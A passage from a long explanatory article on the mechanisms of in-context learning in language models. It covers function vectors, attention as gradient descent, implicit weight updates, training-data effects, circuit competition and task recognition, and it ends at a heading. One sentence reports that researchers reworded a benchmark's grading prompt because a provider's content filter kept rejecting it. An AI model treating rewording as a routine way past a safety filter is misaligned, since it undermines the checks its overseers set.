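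Their extraction procedure starts with prompts that demonstrate one task, such as giving antonyms, and that the model completes correctly. They record the output of every attention head at the last token and average it over these prompts. Then they make a second set in which each word has a random partner, for example "hot: short, tall: late", so the model can no longer infer the task reliably. While the model processes one of these scrambled prompts, they replace one head's output with that head's average from the correct prompts and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. They repeat this for every head and for many tasks.

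In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues kept the 10 heads, out of 448, with the largest average effect. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on good prompts for that task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of selected heads and $\bar{a}^{\,t}$ is the average output of one head on task $t$. To use the vector, they gave the model a new prompt and, without changing the weights, added $v_t$ to the running vector of the prompt's last token about a third of the way through the layers.

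The table gives average accuracy over six tasks: giving antonyms, capitalising a word, naming a country's capital, translating from English to French, forming the past tense and forming the plural. In the first pair of columns the prompt was a word with no examples, and in the second pair it contained scrambled examples.

| Model | Bare word | Bare word + vector | Scrambled examples | Scrambled examples + vector |
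|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Todd and colleagues tested only words that the model got right when it had ten proper examples. Their figures therefore measure how much of the model's few-shot ability one vector recovers, and they overstate accuracy on words in general. On 34 further tasks, with a bare word as the prompt, the vector gave 46.1% accuracy for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2. The choice of heads mattered. When the researchers instead added the average state of a whole layer, GPT-J reached only 9.5% on bare words. Accuracy also varied by task, from 19.7% for past tenses to 83.2% for capital cities in one set of tests.

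The vectors came from lists of word pairs, but they also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of x, I usually", GPT-J never continued with the opposite of x without the antonym vector, and did so 61.1% of the time with it. With the translation vector, it completed "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours", French for "every day". This is good evidence that each vector represents the task rather than the layout of the examples.

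#### What the vector contains

A function vector does more than make certain words more likely, such as the names of capitals. Todd and colleagues converted vectors directly into word probabilities. The vector for capital cities did favour Moscow, Bangkok and Paris, and the plural vector favoured plural nouns. But when they built substitute vectors that favoured the same hundred words as the real ones, the substitute for antonyms scored 4.8%, against 48.2% for the real vector. Adding a vector in late layers also had much less effect than adding it in early or middle ones, so the vector apparently sets off a procedure that later layers carry out.

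The vectors can, to some extent, be added and subtracted. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item in a list, added the vector for naming the capital of the first country in a list, and subtracted the vector for copying the first item. With the resulting vector, GPT-J gave the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it saw ten ordinary examples of that task. The same method failed for translating the last item into French, with 6% accuracy compared with 45% from ordinary examples.

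Function vectors explain how a prompt can select a procedure, but not where the procedure comes from. In these tests it was already in the weights, since GPT-J had learned French vocabulary and capital cities during pretraining. The tasks were also simple, and most required answers of only a word or two. Todd and colleagues said their vectors were not yet a complete account of in-context learning.

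Later studies have extended the method and found some of its limits. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) adapts the extraction to prompts other than lists of examples. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracts function vectors from newer open models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with up to 27 billion weights. The vectors failed to make the Gemma 3 models perform a task without examples. When a task combined several unrelated subtasks, a vector tended to cover only a limited part of the work, which makes it less likely that one vector could represent a whole page of interacting rules.

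### Attention as gradient descent

Suppose a prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the number that goes with 3. A person sees that the second number is double the first and answers 6. This rule can only come from the examples, since another prompt could use tripling. Two groups, working in parallel, asked whether a transformer could find such a rule by running a learning algorithm inside its layers.

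Gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights in training, can also fit a line to these two pairs. Let the model be $y = wx$, where the slope $w$ is unknown and starts at 0. Its error on the examples is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2$$

The derivative of the error with respect to $w$ is $\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)\,x_i$, so a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that reduces the error gives

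$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha \sum_i (w x_i - y_i)\, x_i$$

With $w = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the new slope is $0.1 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 1$. The prediction for the input 3 is therefore 3, which is too low but closer than the original prediction of 0.

Because the slope started at zero, the prediction for a new input $x_q$ after this one step is

$$w_{\text{new}}\, x_q = \alpha \sum_i y_i\,(x_i\, x_q)$$

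The right-hand side has the form of attention. The new input $x_q$ is the query, each example's input $x_i$ is a key and each example's output $y_i$ is a value. The head multiplies the query by each key to get a score, multiplies each value by its score, and adds the results. In the example the scores are $1 \times 3 = 3$ and $2 \times 3 = 6$, so the prediction is $0.1 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 3$, the same as after a step of gradient descent, but attention gets there without computing the slope.

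This head differs from ordinary attention only in lacking softmax, which would turn the scores into shares that add up to one. Researchers call this simplified version linear attention. The factor 0.1 is in the head's output matrix $P$. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proved that the equivalence holds for inputs and outputs with any number of dimensions. The paper averages the error over the $N$ examples, so the 0.1 here corresponds to its step size divided by $N$.

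#### Adding layers

A second layer can take a second step. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, a layer updates the examples as well as the new input. It subtracts the current slope's prediction from each example's output, which leaves 1 and 2 in place of 2 and 4. The next layer applies the same operation to these remainders and adds its result to the prediction for the new input.

| Layer | Outputs still to explain | Amount the layer adds for input 3 | Prediction | Equivalent slope |
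|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 4 | 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.1 × (0.5 × 3 + 1 × 6) = 0.75 | 5.25 | 1.75 |

Each layer halves the remaining error, and the prediction approaches 6. The number of layers limits how many steps the network can take, so a shallow network stops short of the right answer.

The step size matters too. If the examples were (10, 20) and (20, 40), the same step size of 0.1 would produce a slope of 100 after one layer, and a prediction of 300 for the input 3. A network with a fixed step size will therefore do well only on numbers about as large as those in its training data.

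#### Do trained networks do this?

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not produce them. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single layer of linear attention on randomly generated problems, using a new one each time. Most had ten examples and ten input dimensions. The trained layer's predictions agreed closely with those of one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched the hand-constructed ones after correcting for an arbitrary difference in scale. When the inputs were larger than in training, the layer's errors and gradient descent's errors grew together, as expected from the step-size argument.

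Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues reproduced the networks' behaviour with a modified algorithm that also transforms the inputs at each step, which speeds up learning. An MLP placed before the attention layer let a network fit curves, such as sine waves, because the attention layer could then fit a linear model to the MLP's output.

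Each token given to these networks contained both the input and the output of an example, but in a language model's prompt, "hot" and "cold" are separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues separated inputs and outputs, a network with two attention layers matched one step of gradient descent rather than two. They could train this network only after putting softmax back into the first layer. Just before the network's performance jumped, the first layer became sensitive to neighbouring tokens. They concluded that this layer copied information between those tokens to join each input to its output, and that the second layer then did the learning. The previous-token head in an induction circuit does a similar job, so the copying and gradient descent accounts may describe successive stages of one process.

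In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer can carry out a gradient step on one example with a fixed number of layers. They also proved that it can carry out an update from ridge regression, which computes the best-fitting line directly while discouraging large slopes. They then trained ordinary transformers on random linear problems with 40 examples each. When the data contained no noise, their 16-layer network agreed best with least squares, which finds the line with the smallest total error, and much less well with one step of gradient descent. For the two pairs above, least squares divides $1 \times 2 + 2 \times 4 = 10$ by $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$ to get a slope of 2 directly, and so predicts 6.

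The algorithm that fitted best also changed with the network's depth and the amount of noise in the data. Akyürek and colleagues could partly recover the fitted slopes from the network's internal activity, which supports the idea that it builds a small model of the data as it reads. Both studies show that a transformer can learn a new relationship from examples in its context. They provide weaker evidence that it does so by gradient descent, since a deep enough network can find a better method.

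### The objection from real language models

Both groups trained their networks only on small regression problems, while a language model learns from ordinary text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi of Johns Hopkins University argued in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) that researchers had conflated two claims. The first is that some setting of a transformer's weights makes it perform gradient descent, and the second is that pretraining on text produces such weights. The regression studies support only the first claim.

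The hand-built weights look unlike those of real models. For vectors the size of LLaMA's, the construction by von Oswald and colleagues needs key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero. LLaMA's own matrices have nowhere near as many entries close to zero. The construction's output matrix, which is meant to stay fixed, also contains the step size divided by $N$, the number of examples. It would have to change whenever the number of examples changed, and with no examples it would be infinite. Over a stretch of GPT-J's training, the model's weights also kept changing while its ability to classify news stories from examples stayed about the same. The ability must therefore exist across a wide range of weights, so one special solution can't be the whole explanation.

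Another test is whether the order of the examples matters. In the worked example, swapping the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) leaves the sum unchanged, so a gradient step that uses all the examples at once gives the same answer in any order. But when Shen and colleagues put eight news stories into LLaMA-7B's context in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably. The construction by Akyürek and colleagues processes examples one at a time, so order could matter there too. However, Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA with two standard methods that are sensitive to order, and its predictions varied much less than they did with in-context learning.

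They also compared the two kinds of learning directly by giving LLaMA-7B between one and eight examples from each of four text classification datasets, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. In-context learning was usually more accurate. The lists of the ten most probable next words overlapped less between in-context learning and fine-tuning than between two in-context runs with the examples in a different order. Fine-tuning caught up only with far more data. Its accuracy rose from 42% with 8 examples to 69% with 512 on a news dataset, and from 49% to 75% on a dataset of film reviews.

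These results are strong evidence against the idea that showing a language model examples is the same as fine-tuning it on them. They are weaker evidence against a learning algorithm inside the network, because fine-tuning for 200 passes over eight examples tends to overfit, while a few well-chosen steps on a small internal model might not. Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned only selected parts of LLaMA, to imitate such an internal model, and again found a mismatch. But they could not test every possible part, and they described the equivalence as an open hypothesis. They suspected that LLaMA often recognises the task from the examples and then relies on what it already knows, which would fit the function vector results.

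### Context as a temporary change to the weights

Dherin and colleagues avoid the dispute over which algorithm a model runs by proving something that holds for all of them. Consider one transformer layer, in which attention passes its output to an MLP, and suppose that the MLP starts by multiplying this output by a weight matrix $W$. For a given token, let $a$ be the output of attention when the context is missing and $a + \delta$ the output when it is present. The context changes the result from $Wa$ to $W(a + \delta)$. The same result would follow without the context if the matrix were $W + \Delta W$, as long as $\Delta W\,a = W\delta$. The smallest change that satisfies this is

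$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

With single numbers in place of vectors, let $W = 4$, $a = 2$ and $\delta = 1$. With the context, the MLP receives $4 \times (2 + 1) = 12$. The formula gives $\Delta W = (4 \times 1) \times 2 / 2^2 = 2$, so the altered weight is $4 + 2 = 6$. Without the context, this weight gives the same result, $6 \times 2 = 12$.

Although $\Delta W$ is a full-sized matrix, it has rank one, meaning it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. It changes how the MLP responds to inputs along the direction of $a$ and doesn't change its response to perpendicular inputs. The fine-tuning method LoRA adds weights of the same general form, but people train those weights, and they remain in place. In a standard transformer, where each part adds its output to a running vector, the context's effect also includes a separate vector. Dherin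 and colleagues compare this vector to function vectors, and the matrix to the small edits other researchers have used to change single facts in a language model. Their result would connect the two techniques to one underlying effect.

The altered weights describe the computation, but the hardware never calculates $\Delta W$. The weight change also differs from one token to the next, because $a$ and $\delta$ depend on the token being processed. The Tollgate page would correspond to one change when the model reads "queen" and another when it reads "hearts". Dherin and colleagues approximated the effect of a context with one fixed change by averaging over up to 100 sample inputs, and the approximation improved as they added samples. They used a single-layer network on regression problems, a much simpler setting than storing a manual in a chatbot's weights.

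The theorem holds for any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, and for any context, including one that misleads the model. So it can't explain why a useful context improves the output. Dherin and colleagues show that the changes build up token by token like steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of additions can take this form with a suitable choice of error measure. The link to gradient descent is more substantial for linear attention with specially chosen weights, where the change equals one gradient step on the examples, as in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues.

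Their experiments add some evidence for networks trained on regression. A 10-layer transformer with altered weights and no context reproduced the normal computation to within about one part in a million. The implied weight changes also reduced the error about as fast as fine-tuning on the same examples, and pointed in similar directions. When the researchers replaced attention with a recurrent network, the implied changes became erratic instead of shrinking as more examples were added. This may help explain why transformers learn from context better than standard recurrent networks do. The experiments do not answer the objection by Shen and colleagues, whose evidence came from a model pretrained on text.

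### Different circuits in the same design

A transformer may use different methods for different prompts, so the accounts above may each describe part of what a large model does. Some of the clearest evidence comes from *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, in which Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a two-layer network on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from one of a fixed set of random processes in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one.

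A network can predict such a sequence well in two ways. It can find earlier appearances of the current symbol in the context and count what came next, which works for any process, including new ones. Or it can infer which of its training processes produced the sequence and use that process's probabilities, which are stored in its weights. The second method needs less context to predict well, but it fails on processes that were not in the training data.

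Gibson and colleagues found both methods in networks of the same design. The method a network learned depended on how many processes it had trained on and on competition between circuits during training. They traced the connections behind each method by disabling them one at a time. Counting relied on an induction head that averaged over all the matches instead of copying a single one. For recall, the network attended to the whole context and condensed it into a vector that identified the process. That vector changed how the later layer responded to the current symbol, much as a function vector selects a task.

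## What kind of training produces the ability?

A network with a suitable design may still not learn from context. Gibson and colleagues found that networks of the same design can learn different methods, and not all of these methods work on unfamiliar data. Most of what researchers know about the cause of these differences comes from small experiments like theirs, in which they generate the training data themselves and change one property of it at a time.

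### Expectations from training, evidence from the prompt

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, attributed in-context learning to pretraining on documents with hidden concepts. In their account, every document has a concept that makes some words likelier to follow others. In a biography, for example, a name is usually followed by a nationality and then an occupation. A model that infers the concept early predicts the next words better, so pretraining rewards this inference. The model then does the same with a few-shot prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", it continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

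In statistical terms, pretraining gives the model a prior, which is a probability for each concept before any evidence comes in. The prompt supplies the evidence. If $c$ stands for a concept, then

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c p(\text{output} \mid c, \text{prompt})\; p(c \mid \text{prompt}), \qquad p(c \mid \text{prompt}) \propto p(\text{prompt} \mid c)\; p(c)$$

The prediction is an average over concepts. Each concept's weight is its prior multiplied by how likely the prompt would be if that concept were the true one.

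Suppose a prompt contains film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", and the model's prior probability that the labels are flipped is 0.1. The first example is a glowing review labelled "negative". That label has a probability of 0.9 if the labels are flipped and 0.1 if they are normal, because someone could have made a mistake. The example therefore multiplies the odds of flipping by nine, from 1:9 to 9:9, which is a probability of 50%. A second example of the same kind raises the odds to 81:9, or 90%.

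| Examples seen | Belief that the labels are flipped | Probability of "negative" for a new glowing review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 18% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 99% | 89% |

Because each example multiplies the odds, behaviour can switch suddenly. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, two examples would raise the belief to only 7.5%, but a third would raise it to 42% and a fourth to 87%. Someone who tried only two examples would conclude that the model was ignoring them. These numbers are invented, but researchers have tested real language models with flipped labels.

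A few-shot prompt differs from ordinary text because it joins unrelated examples abruptly. A biography, for instance, would not go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that an idealised model still infers the right concept as the number of examples grows, provided that each example gives more information about the concept than the unnatural transitions between examples obscure. Longer examples help because the wording of the inputs also provides evidence about the concept.

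They then trained networks on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt, as the theory predicts. Larger models were also more accurate. In one setting, a 12-layer transformer reached 81% and a 16-layer one 85%, although the two predicted ordinary documents equally well. When all the training documents came from a single concept, extra examples in the prompt did not help. In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from five new concepts. The theory assumes that the prompt's concept was present in pretraining, so on this account a model can only identify tasks that were in its training data. However, five concepts are very few, and other experiments have used thousands.

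### Bursts and rare items

Rare words tend to come in bursts. The name Tollgate is missing from nearly all text but appears repeatedly on the inventor's page. A model has difficulty memorising such a word from training but can easily look back at its earlier uses on the page. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) used 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets to test whether this pattern leads a model to learn from context.

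Each training sequence contained eight characters with their labels and then a ninth, whose label the network had to predict. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the pairs. In bursty sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times among the eight, so the network could also find its label in the context. To test for in-context learning, the researchers showed the network two characters it had never seen, four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. A separate test used familiar characters that did not appear in the context, so only memorised labels could help.

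The networks learned better from context and memorised less when a larger share of the sequences were bursty. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, so that each appeared less often, had the same effect. In-context learning also improved when a character could have several labels but kept one within a sequence, much as "bank" usually has one meaning throughout a document. To the researchers' surprise, more variety among the drawings of a character also helped, because it hampered memorising more than it hampered learning from context.

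Language models both memorise facts and learn from context, but these networks did one at the expense of the other when all the characters were equally common. Chan and colleagues got them to do both by making some characters much more common than others. In their best setting, frequency was proportional to 1 divided by rank, so the tenth most common character appeared a tenth as often as the most common. Word frequencies in many languages follow roughly the same pattern. The networks memorised the common characters and used the context for new ones. When frequency fell much more steeply with rank, in-context learning declined.

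Recurrent networks of the same size learned nothing from context on this data, which suggests that the transformer's design was also needed. But which design works best depends on the data. When Xie and colleagues trained both kinds of network on artificial documents, the recurrent networks did better, with 96% accuracy against 85% for the 16-layer transformer. Xie and colleagues suspected that their method of generating text happened to suit recurrent networks.

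### How many tasks a network needs

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, quantified the variety of training tasks. They trained transformers on regression problems. In a one-dimensional example, a prompt gives pairs such as (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the number that goes with 3. Their inputs had eight dimensions, so each task had its own set of eight slopes, and they controlled how many different tasks appeared in training.

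A network can solve such problems in two ways. A memorising predictor stores the slopes from training and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. A generalising predictor fits a line of any slope to the examples. Suppose training contained only the slopes 1 and 4. For the two pairs above, slope 1 misses by 1 and 2, and slope 4 misses by 2 and 4, so a memorising predictor would put almost all its weight on slope 1 and predict 3. Ridge regression, a generalising predictor, gives a slope of 10 / 5.25 and predicts 5.7 with the amount of noise that Raventós and colleagues used. The memorising predictor does better on tasks from training but worse on new ones.

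With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, they moved towards ridge regression. Giving the networks more examples of the same tasks made them memorise more faithfully if the number of tasks was below a threshold, which lay between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, the extra examples brought them closer to ridge regression, and they solved new tasks almost as well as possible. These networks learned tasks that were not in their training data, which contradicts the simplest reading of Xie and colleagues.

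Larger networks needed more tasks before they generalised, and a penalty on large weights reduced the number they needed. Both results make sense if networks generalise partly because memorising is too difficult for them.

### The ability can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on much the same task for up to 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences. In-context learning rose, peaked and then faded, while the networks slowly got better at recalling memorised labels. The fading is surprising because looking labels up in the context was enough to solve every training sequence. The training error kept falling throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would have missed the fading.

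Making the networks deeper did not prevent the ability from fading. Using more characters raised its peak and slowed its decline. Moderately uneven frequencies did the same, though they mostly postponed the decline. A penalty on large weights seemed to stop the fading altogether. Singh and colleagues also replaced the drawings with the vectors that LLaMA models use to represent tokens, and the ability again appeared and then faded. They offered early evidence that the circuits for the two methods compete.

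### A race between circuits

Gibson and colleagues studied that competition in networks that could predict a sequence either by counting which symbols had followed the current one earlier in the context or by recalling the probabilities of a process seen in training. They varied the number of processes in training and followed each network as it learned.

Every network began with a cruder method, predicting each symbol according to how common it had been in the context so far. The next steps depended on the number of processes.

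| Training processes | What the network learned next |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Recall, with poor predictions on new processes |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Counting, then recall after longer training |
| More than about 7,000 | Counting, apparently for good |

The boundary at 94 depends on whether a network learns the counting circuit or recall first. The counting circuit, a form of induction head, took about the same number of training steps to appear regardless of the number of processes, while recall took longer to learn when there were more of them. Among 64 networks trained near the boundary that differed only in their random starting weights, some developed the counting circuit early and others never did.

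An early lead decides the race because the network's prediction is roughly a mixture of the two circuits' predictions:

$$\hat{\pi} \approx \vartheta\,\hat{\pi}_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat{\pi}_b$$

Training raises $\vartheta$, circuit $a$'s share of the prediction, if circuit $a$ currently gives the correct symbol a higher probability than circuit $b$ does. It also corrects each circuit in proportion to its share. When $\vartheta$ is 0.9, the corrections to circuit $b$ are scaled by only 0.1, so it learns slowly and may never catch up, even if it would eventually have predicted better.

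Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the speed of each circuit. When they slowed the learning of the counting circuit, without changing what the network could compute, the boundary about doubled. When they sped up recall by telling the network which process had produced each sequence, the boundary rose tenfold.

The counting circuit appears abruptly because its two parts, the copying head and the matching head, are of little use alone. In a simplified network with only a few adjustable numbers, Gibson and colleagues found that small statistical regularities in the sequences slightly strengthen both parts. Once the parts are strong enough to work together, the prediction error drops steeply.

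The boundary at 7,000 probably reflects how many processes the model can recall. The closer the number of processes came to it, the longer the counting method lasted before recall replaced it, and the time roughly quadrupled whenever the remaining distance halved. The figure is approximate because the researchers extrapolated it from this trend, and another measurement gave about 5,000. To find the bottleneck, they built a minimal version of the recall circuit. Lengthening the vector that identifies the process raised the circuit's capacity sharply, and removing one layer from the part that turns this vector into probabilities cut the capacity tenfold. With a long enough vector and enough processes in training, the same circuit could also predict new processes, so generalising doesn't require an induction head.

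### Accuracy against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, accounted for the same switches without looking inside the network. They treated its output as a weighted average of a memorising and a generalising predictor. After $N$ training steps on $D$ different tasks, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

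Here $\Delta L$ is how much better the memorising predictor does on the training data, and the last term reflects how much more complex it is. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the formula to trained networks. To estimate complexity, the researchers compressed the code and data each predictor needs and measured the size of the resulting file. A memorising predictor has to store every training task, so its file grows with $D$.

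Early in training $N$ is small, complexity dominates, and the network generalises. As training goes on, the accuracy term grows until memorising wins, which produces the fading that Singh and colleagues saw. More tasks make memorising more complex and postpone the switch. The two terms are equal when

$$N^{*} = \left[\frac{\Delta K(D)^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the fraction in brackets would quadruple the time before the ability faded.

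The formula fitted the results on three kinds of toy problem very closely. For regression, its predictions explained 97% of the variation in the networks' outputs on average. Wider networks behaved as if complexity were penalised less and memorised more, which agrees with what Raventós and colleagues found for larger networks. The formula has more difficulty explaining the slowed circuits in the experiments by Gibson and colleagues, because slower learning in one circuit changes neither the accuracy nor the complexity of either predictor. Complexity and accuracy may determine which method the network uses after long training, while the race determines which it reaches first.

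Researchers have not settled whether the ability ever becomes permanent. Raventós and colleagues found that, above a threshold number of training tasks, longer training brought networks closer to the generalising predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks drift slowly towards memorising even with many tasks, although their formula allows the switch to take practically forever once the generalising and memorising predictors give nearly the same answers.

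The two groups also disagree about whether to call the generalising networks Bayesian. Raventós and colleagues called them non-Bayesian, because memorising the training tasks gives the best predictions on them. Wurgaft and colleagues replied that generalising can be the best strategy for a learner whose prior favours simple solutions. A Bayesian forecaster that gives an event a 70% chance must also expect its forecasts after one more observation to average 70%, and *AutoElicit* (2024) describes evidence that large language models break this rule. The Bayesian account therefore works better as an explanation of why inferring the task helps prediction than as an exact description of a large model's calculations.

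### The match between training and use

More varied training can also hurt performance. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the error of a simplified attention network on regression problems. One part of the error depends on how well the training tasks match the test tasks. Adding training tasks lowered the error when both sets of tasks varied along the same input features, but could raise it when the test tasks depended on features that had mattered little in training.

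A network might train on house-price problems in which floor area matters a lot and age hardly at all. The more of these problems it sees, the more strongly its weights will favour floor area, which would hurt it in a market where age decides the price. A measure of how closely the training tasks match the test tasks predicted errors in both a simplified network and ordinary transformers trained on regression. In the simplified network, though, training on tasks exactly like the test tasks was not always best.

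The examples within a prompt can be related to one another too. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, showed that weakly correlated examples act like a shorter prompt of independent ones. If the prompt has $\ell$ examples, its effective length is

$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell$$

where $\rho$ is the amount of noise and $k_2$ measures the correlation, starting at 1 for independent examples. With 128 examples, noise of 0.01 and a $k_2$ of 2, the prompt is worth about 64 independent examples. Twenty near-identical demonstrations would, by the same logic, teach much less than twenty varied ones.

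Correlation helped when the new question was related to the examples just before it. The gain was modest for linear attention and much larger for softmax attention, the kind used in real language models. Softmax attention can give more weight to the most relevant examples. In ordinary text, a sentence is usually related to the ones before it.

### From toy networks to large models

The thresholds do not apply directly to language models. They range from 94 processes in one experiment to more than 16,000 regression tasks in another, where a smaller network had a threshold of about 2,900. Nobody knows how many tasks a web-scale text corpus contains, or how to count them. The toy problems also allow only a few strategies, while a language model may mix many.

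Fading seems less of a concern for large models than the toy results suggest. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning in real language models throughout training and found that it stayed roughly constant after it suddenly appeared. One plausible reason is that web text contains far more rare names and one-off patterns than any network can memorise, which would put language models above the upper boundary that Gibson and colleagues found. Developers who train small models on repeated data have more reason to check for fading.

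The qualitative findings have better support. Varied tasks favoured in-context learning in several toy experiments with different designs, and burstiness, rare items and uneven frequencies are normal in language. Both circuits that Gibson and colleagues traced have counterparts in large models, namely induction heads and function vectors.

### Training for the ability

Developers deliberately trained TabPFN and Skild AI's S1 on a huge variety of small learning problems. For language models, one approach is to fine-tune on documents that contain unfamiliar information. Dou and colleagues proposed pairing such documents with tasks that require the new information, so that the model cannot rely on its pretraining.

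*Context-CoT* (2026) tried something close to this. It built a set of contexts with questions and answers, had a teacher model write out the reasoning, filtered the results and fine-tuned models on what remained. On CL-bench, one model's success rate rose by 3.79 percentage points to 12.85%, and another's rose by 4.53 points to 7.57%. Both models still scored below all ten frontier models that Dou and colleagues had tested.

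*Learning to Learn from Context* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) alters public documents so that a model that has memorised the original must still get the changed details from the page. Its CL-bench scores may not be strictly comparable with others. The team had to change the brackets in the benchmark's official grading prompt because OpenAI's content filter rejected many requests that used it.

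Reinforcement learning can train a model to learn from its own attempts. Ordinary methods reward each attempt separately, which discourages exploration. Suppose a safe action earns 0.5, while exploring earns nothing at first but reveals an action worth 1. The safe action is better for a single attempt, but over three attempts it earns 1.5 and exploring earns 2. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) introduced LaMer, a method that optimises the reward across several attempts and has the model reflect on feedback between them, without updating its weights during use.

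LaMer outperformed agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning by 11% on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14% on Minesweeper and 19% on a simulated shopping site. It also did better on harder tasks and on tasks that were not in training, where memorised solutions help little. All of these are small, well-defined environments with clear feedback, which most office work lacks.

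## Does the model learn something new or recognise something it already knows?

A few-shot prompt can improve a model's answers in two ways. It can show the model which of its existing skills to use, as a list of translated words does. It can also teach the model a rule or fact that its weights don't contain, as finished rounds of Tollgate would have to.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call these effects task recognition and task learning. A model that only recognises a task uses the kinds of inputs and labels in the prompt, and it makes no difference which label goes with which input. For demonstrations with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, and a new input $x$,

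$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

The left side of the equation contains the input-label pairs, while the right side contains the same inputs and labels as two separate lists. A list of film reviews and a list of the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment analysis. If the model learns a mapping from the examples, the equation fails, because the prediction depends on which label goes with which input.

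A correct answer to an ordinary prompt is compatible with both accounts. Researchers therefore change the prompt so that the accounts predict different results.

| Change to the prompt | If the model only recognises the task | If the model learns from the pairs or the material |
|---|---|---|
| Give each example a random label | Accuracy barely falls | Accuracy falls towards guessing |
| Swap the two labels throughout | The answers stay the same | The answers swap too |
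| Replace the labels with arbitrary symbols | Accuracy falls towards guessing | Accuracy holds up |
| Supply material that was absent from pretraining | The material doesn't help | The material helps |

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They used six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights, scored each model's answers in two ways, and put 16 examples in each prompt. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. When every label was wrong, GPT-J still kept 97% of the benefit of correct demonstrations on multiple-choice questions, but its classification score dropped by nearly 10%.

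Other changes lowered performance more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated source, most of the setups they tried lost 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered performance by 5 to 16 points under the usual way of scoring, in which the model predicts the label from the input. The examples evidently helped by showing what sort of text to expect, which answers were allowed and how to lay them out. Using more than eight examples hardly helped further.

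These results show that the models did not need the pairs, but they don't show that the models were unable to use them. After pretraining, a model could already do most of the tasks, such as judging sentiment or spotting hate speech. Several of the smaller models also did no better than guessing on many datasets even with correct labels, so incorrect labels could not lower their scores much. GPT-3 was tested on only six of the 26 datasets.

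One of the six models, MetaICL, had extra training on many datasets formatted as few-shot prompts. It lost only 0.1 to 0.9 points with random labels. Training on familiar kinds of task may therefore teach a model to ignore how the examples pair inputs with labels, which helps explain why later training methods use altered documents and invented facts.

### Flipped and meaningless labels

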